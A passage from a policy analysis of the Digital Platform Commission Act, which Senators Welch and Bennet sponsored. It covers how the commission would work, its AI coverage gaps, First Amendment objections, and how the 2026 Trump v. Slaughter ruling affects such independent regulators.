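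OpenAI made its formal request to Congress on 9 September. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the requests included independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". Such gates would require developers to check whether a model behaves as intended before they release it.

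The list did not include a new licensing agency, but the gates could work much like licenses if a federal body decides whether a model passes. In that case, Altman has mostly returned to the position he gave Welch. If the company decides for itself, the government has no more power to stop a release than under the testing plan Altman favored in June.

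## The Digital Platform Commission bill and what followed

In his May remarks, Welch mentioned a "Digital Commission Act" that he and Michael Bennet had introduced the year before. He meant the Digital Platform Commission Act. Bennet introduced it in the Senate on 12 May 2022. Welch, then in the House, introduced a House version a week later, according to LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022). Both versions died when that Congress ended. On 18 May 2023, two days after the hearing, the two senators introduced a revised bill, S. 1671.

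The idea for the commission predates ChatGPT. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on internet policy, traced the bill's regulatory concepts to *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, a 2019 book by Harold Feld, the group's senior vice president. Bennet also credited Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In his 2022 press release, which Vote Smart reproduces, Welch named the FCC and the SEC as models. He complained about disinformation and conspiracy theories on large platforms but did not mention AI.

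### How the commission would work

Under the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, the President would appoint five commissioners for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and choose the chair. No more than three could belong to the same party, and none could have a financial interest in a company that the commission significantly regulates.

The commission could make binding rules, demand information from platforms and investigate complaints. It could order a company to stop a violation or compensate the victims. A platform that knowingly broke the law would pay fines of up to 15 percent of its annual global revenue.

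The bill would also let people sue in federal court, without going to the commission first, if they claim that a platform's violation harmed them. This resembles the right to sue that Hawley wanted. The bill encourages the commission to base its rules on a duty of care, which IBM supported.

An 18-member Code Council would propose technical standards and "behavioral codes" for the commission to adopt, change or reject. Six members would represent platforms, six would come from nonprofits, universities and similar bodies, and six would be technical experts. Wheeler considered this the most important part of the bill, because codes could adapt to new technology more easily than rigid rules.

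The timetable is fairly slow. The Council would vote on a proposal 180 to 360 days after the process began. The public would then have 45 to 90 days to comment, and formal rulemaking would follow. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. The commission could write rules without the Council, but it would lose the outside expertise the Council is supposed to provide.

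The Council would also give the companies a formal role in drafting their own rules. A platform representative would always be its chair or vice chair. Marcus's warning about regulatory capture applies here, although the companies would have only a third of the seats and the Council could not issue rules itself.

The commission would designate a platform "systemically important" if it was open to the public, had significant user engagement, operated across state lines and had a large national impact. Within 180 days of the Senate confirming a third commissioner, the commission would have to decide whether to make rules for these platforms on auditing algorithms and publishing regular assessments of the risks from harmful content.

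The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) that the revised bill would require certain platforms to conduct audits and risk assessments. This overstates the text, because the commission could decide not to require them. The commission would, however, have to issue an age-appropriate design code for children within the same 180 days.

The bill authorizes $100 million for the first year, rising to $500 million a year by 2027. That partly meets Blumenthal's objection about resources, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Expertise is harder to secure. The bill lets the commission recruit engineers as unpaid volunteers to watch for violations. Bennet later conceded that in the public sector "we can't afford the people that we need," but he hoped the mission would attract them.

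### AI in the bill and in Welch's testimony

The 2023 version added AI mainly by widening two definitions. The 2022 bill defined an "algorithmic process" as one that determines how a platform presents information to its users, such as the order of search results, according to the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022) from Bennet's office. The new version added processes that make decisions or generate content, and expanded the definition of a digital platform to mention "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes." It also added a finding that generative AI threatens to magnify the harms of social media.

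Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) quotes Welch's statement on the new bill, which called for "comprehensive oversight of social media companies." The quoted statement did not mention AI, although Bennet's statement mentioned AI tools.

Two days earlier, Welch had said that nobody should build an AI system without a license and an independent test, but his bill requires neither. The word "licensee" appears once, in a sentence about who receives the commission's reports, and is apparently left over from the Communications Act of 1934, which has almost the same sentence about the FCC. The commission could require independent audits, but these would check the accuracy of a platform's risk assessments, so they would generally come after the public had started using the service. The commission might try to create a license under its general rulemaking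 power, but a court would probably want clearer permission from Congress for such a large step.

The bill would also not cover most AI developers that run no platform. The commission would have authority only over digital platforms, which the bill defines as online services that act as intermediaries. A laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house is not an intermediary, even if the model is dangerous. The bill would therefore not cover the very powerful models that Altman wanted the government to license until somebody offered them through an online service.

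Whether the bill covered ChatGPT itself is less clear. The bill defines a platform as a service that facilitates interactions between users "and" between users and either sellers or the service itself. Read literally, this requires a service to do both, and a chatbot that each person uses alone does only the second. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023) from Bennet's office has "or" instead, so the sponsors probably meant to cover chatbots, but a company contesting a fine would rely on the statute. Even if ChatGPT counted as a platform, it would probably not have been "systemically important" in 2023, because its users did not engage with one another. Without that status, it would not have been subject to the rules on audits and risk assessments.

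The bill also has little on some of the harms Welch had listed. It has no provisions on intellectual property and deals with economic change mainly in terms of competition and small business.

The most likely explanation for these gaps is that Welch and Bennet adapted a bill about social media. Welch would have needed a substantially different bill to put his license into law.

### The free-speech objection

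The technology blog Techdirt attacked the original bill in *Everyone's Got Terrible Regulations For Internet Companies* (2022). It argued that recommendations are opinions, so a rule on how a platform recommends posts regulates speech. It objected in particular to the power to require that algorithms be free of "deceptive bias", and predicted that a future Trump administration would abuse that power. It also rejected the sponsors' comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which does not regulate speech.

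On the right, The Blaze's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* raised the opposite fear, that commissioners appointed by President Biden would impose rules on Elon Musk's Twitter. It also warned that the Code Council would include several "disinformation" experts. That is an exaggeration, because disinformation is only one of several fields that would qualify someone for the six seats reserved for nonprofits and academics. The bill seems to leave the commission a lot of discretion, since the two critics had opposite political worries about the same powers.

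Welch and Bennet do not seem to have answered these critics directly. Their implicit answer is in the bill, which exempts organizations that mainly publish their own news reporting, lists "a diversity of views" among the commission's purposes, and includes a finding that earlier federal regulation was consistent with the First Amendment. Phil Verveer of the Harvard Kennedy School praised the bill's respect for free expression in *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), a press release from Bennet's office.

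This answer is fairly weak because a finding does not limit what the commission can do, and the news exemption does not protect ordinary people who post on a platform. The Communications Act expressly denies the FCC the power to censor broadcasts, but S. 1671 has no equivalent clause.

The objection has also become stronger since 2023. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed. The commission's rules on audits and disclosure might survive a challenge, but rules about what an algorithm may recommend would be much harder to defend.

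### Welch's advocacy after the hearing

Welch submitted written questions for a Commerce subcommittee's AI hearing on 12 September 2023. On 31 October, he and Bennet defended their bill at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Techlash* (Brookings, 2023) is the transcript of that event.

The moderator, Cecilia Kang of The New York Times, asked why Congress should not expand an existing agency such as the FTC. Welch had not discussed that alternative in May. He answered that technology companies affect so much of life that the public needs well-funded experts working on the problem every day. He said members of Congress kept introducing "one-off" bills that would never succeed, and recalled starting a privacy working group with Marsha Blackburn in 2013.

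This is a good argument for a permanent regulator, but the FTC is already permanent. The sponsors' one-page summary, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), gives a better reason for a new agency: the FTC has a whole economy to watch and has tended to react to problems after they arise. Wheeler added that existing agencies work under statutes from the industrial era. He had run the FCC under a 1934 law that predated widespread television.

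Wheeler's experience also counts somewhat against the bill, because a new statute would eventually become outdated too. Bennet had described the new commission as "an FCC for digital platforms" in a June speech, which his office published as *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023). Under the bill, an independent panel would review the commission after at least five years and recommend whether to keep it, but only Congress could change the law.

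Kang also asked how to balance regulation with competition from China, the first peril Altman had named in May. Welch said he would not talk much about China because, for him, the bill was about rebuilding communities. He thought people were much more worried about social media than about AI.

An audience member, Michael Nelson of the Carnegie Endowment, put the chance of ever seeing a comprehensive digital agency at one in a thousand. He blamed regulatory capture, campaign finance and companies that use regulation to gain an advantage. Welch agreed that money in politics was a grave problem and criticized the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, which allowed unlimited independent political spending by corporations, but he did not explain how his commission would resist capture.

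Kang had also asked whether the bill had Republican support. Welch did not name a supporter, though he said that parents and small businesses in red and blue states had the same concerns. Three months later, on 24 January 2024, Welch, Bennet, Graham and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asking for a new federal regulator. Graham, a Republican, had his own bill with Warren for a commission, so his signature was not an endorsement of S. 1671.

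The letter appears in *Sen. Welch Joins Sens. Bennet, Graham and Warren in Urging Congressional Leadership* (2024), from Welch's office. The senators warned that "it would be a mistake to fixate on AI" and neglect the wider technology industry. They also argued that dividing oversight among several agencies would leave gaps for companies to exploit. Marcus had made a similar point to Durbin.

S. 1671 went to the Commerce Committee the day Bennet introduced it. LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records no later action, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Neither senator appears to have reintroduced it.

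Welch has since pursued narrower legislation. In March 2025, he reintroduced a bill that would remove some Section 230 protection from platforms that knowingly host false information about how elections are run. *Welch Reintroduces the Digital Integrity in Democracy Act* (2025), from his office, lists four Democratic colleagues who joined him. The bill addresses the harm he ranked first in May 2023, but through liability rather than an agency. It is also the kind of one-off bill he criticized at Brookings. It is unconfirmed whether he still wants a single agency for social media and AI.

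### The law as of December 2026

The United States still has no federal agency dedicated to regulating AI, and no federal law requires a license to build or release an AI system. In late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). AI bills were still in committee when Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described lawmakers' plans for the Congress that convenes in January.

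Pressure for a law has grown. Vermont's other senator, Bernie Sanders, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed giving the government power to block risky training, which Welch's bill would not do. That month, Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported one senator's proposal for a select committee, which could help Congress write a law but could not regulate companies.

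Congress could probably no longer make Welch's proposed commission independent of the President in the way he had in mind. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot limit the President's power to fire members of the FTC. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had supported independent commissions, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

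The Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding regulations, decides cases or sues on behalf of the United States, and that the President must control anyone who exercises that power. Welch's commission would do all of these things. The Court ruled only on the FTC. On the same day, it let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," which a new commission for digital platforms would lack.

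S. 1671 never had a clause protecting commissioners from dismissal. This mattered less in 2023. The law that created the SEC has no such clause either, but courts had generally assumed that SEC commissioners were safe from dismissal without cause, an assumption that is now very hard to defend.

A President could also get around the bill's other safeguards by firing two of the five commissioners. The remaining three could all belong to the President's party, and they would be enough for the commission to act. This makes Techdirt's worry about political abuse more serious, and it makes Welch's commission much more like the "Cabinet-level organization" that Marcus had suggested.

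The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a larger quorum or a supermajority vote. If the commission needed four votes to act, for example, the President's party could not make rules alone. But two commissioners or two vacancies could then block any decision. Welch wanted an agency because Congress was too slow, but this safeguard could slow the agency too.
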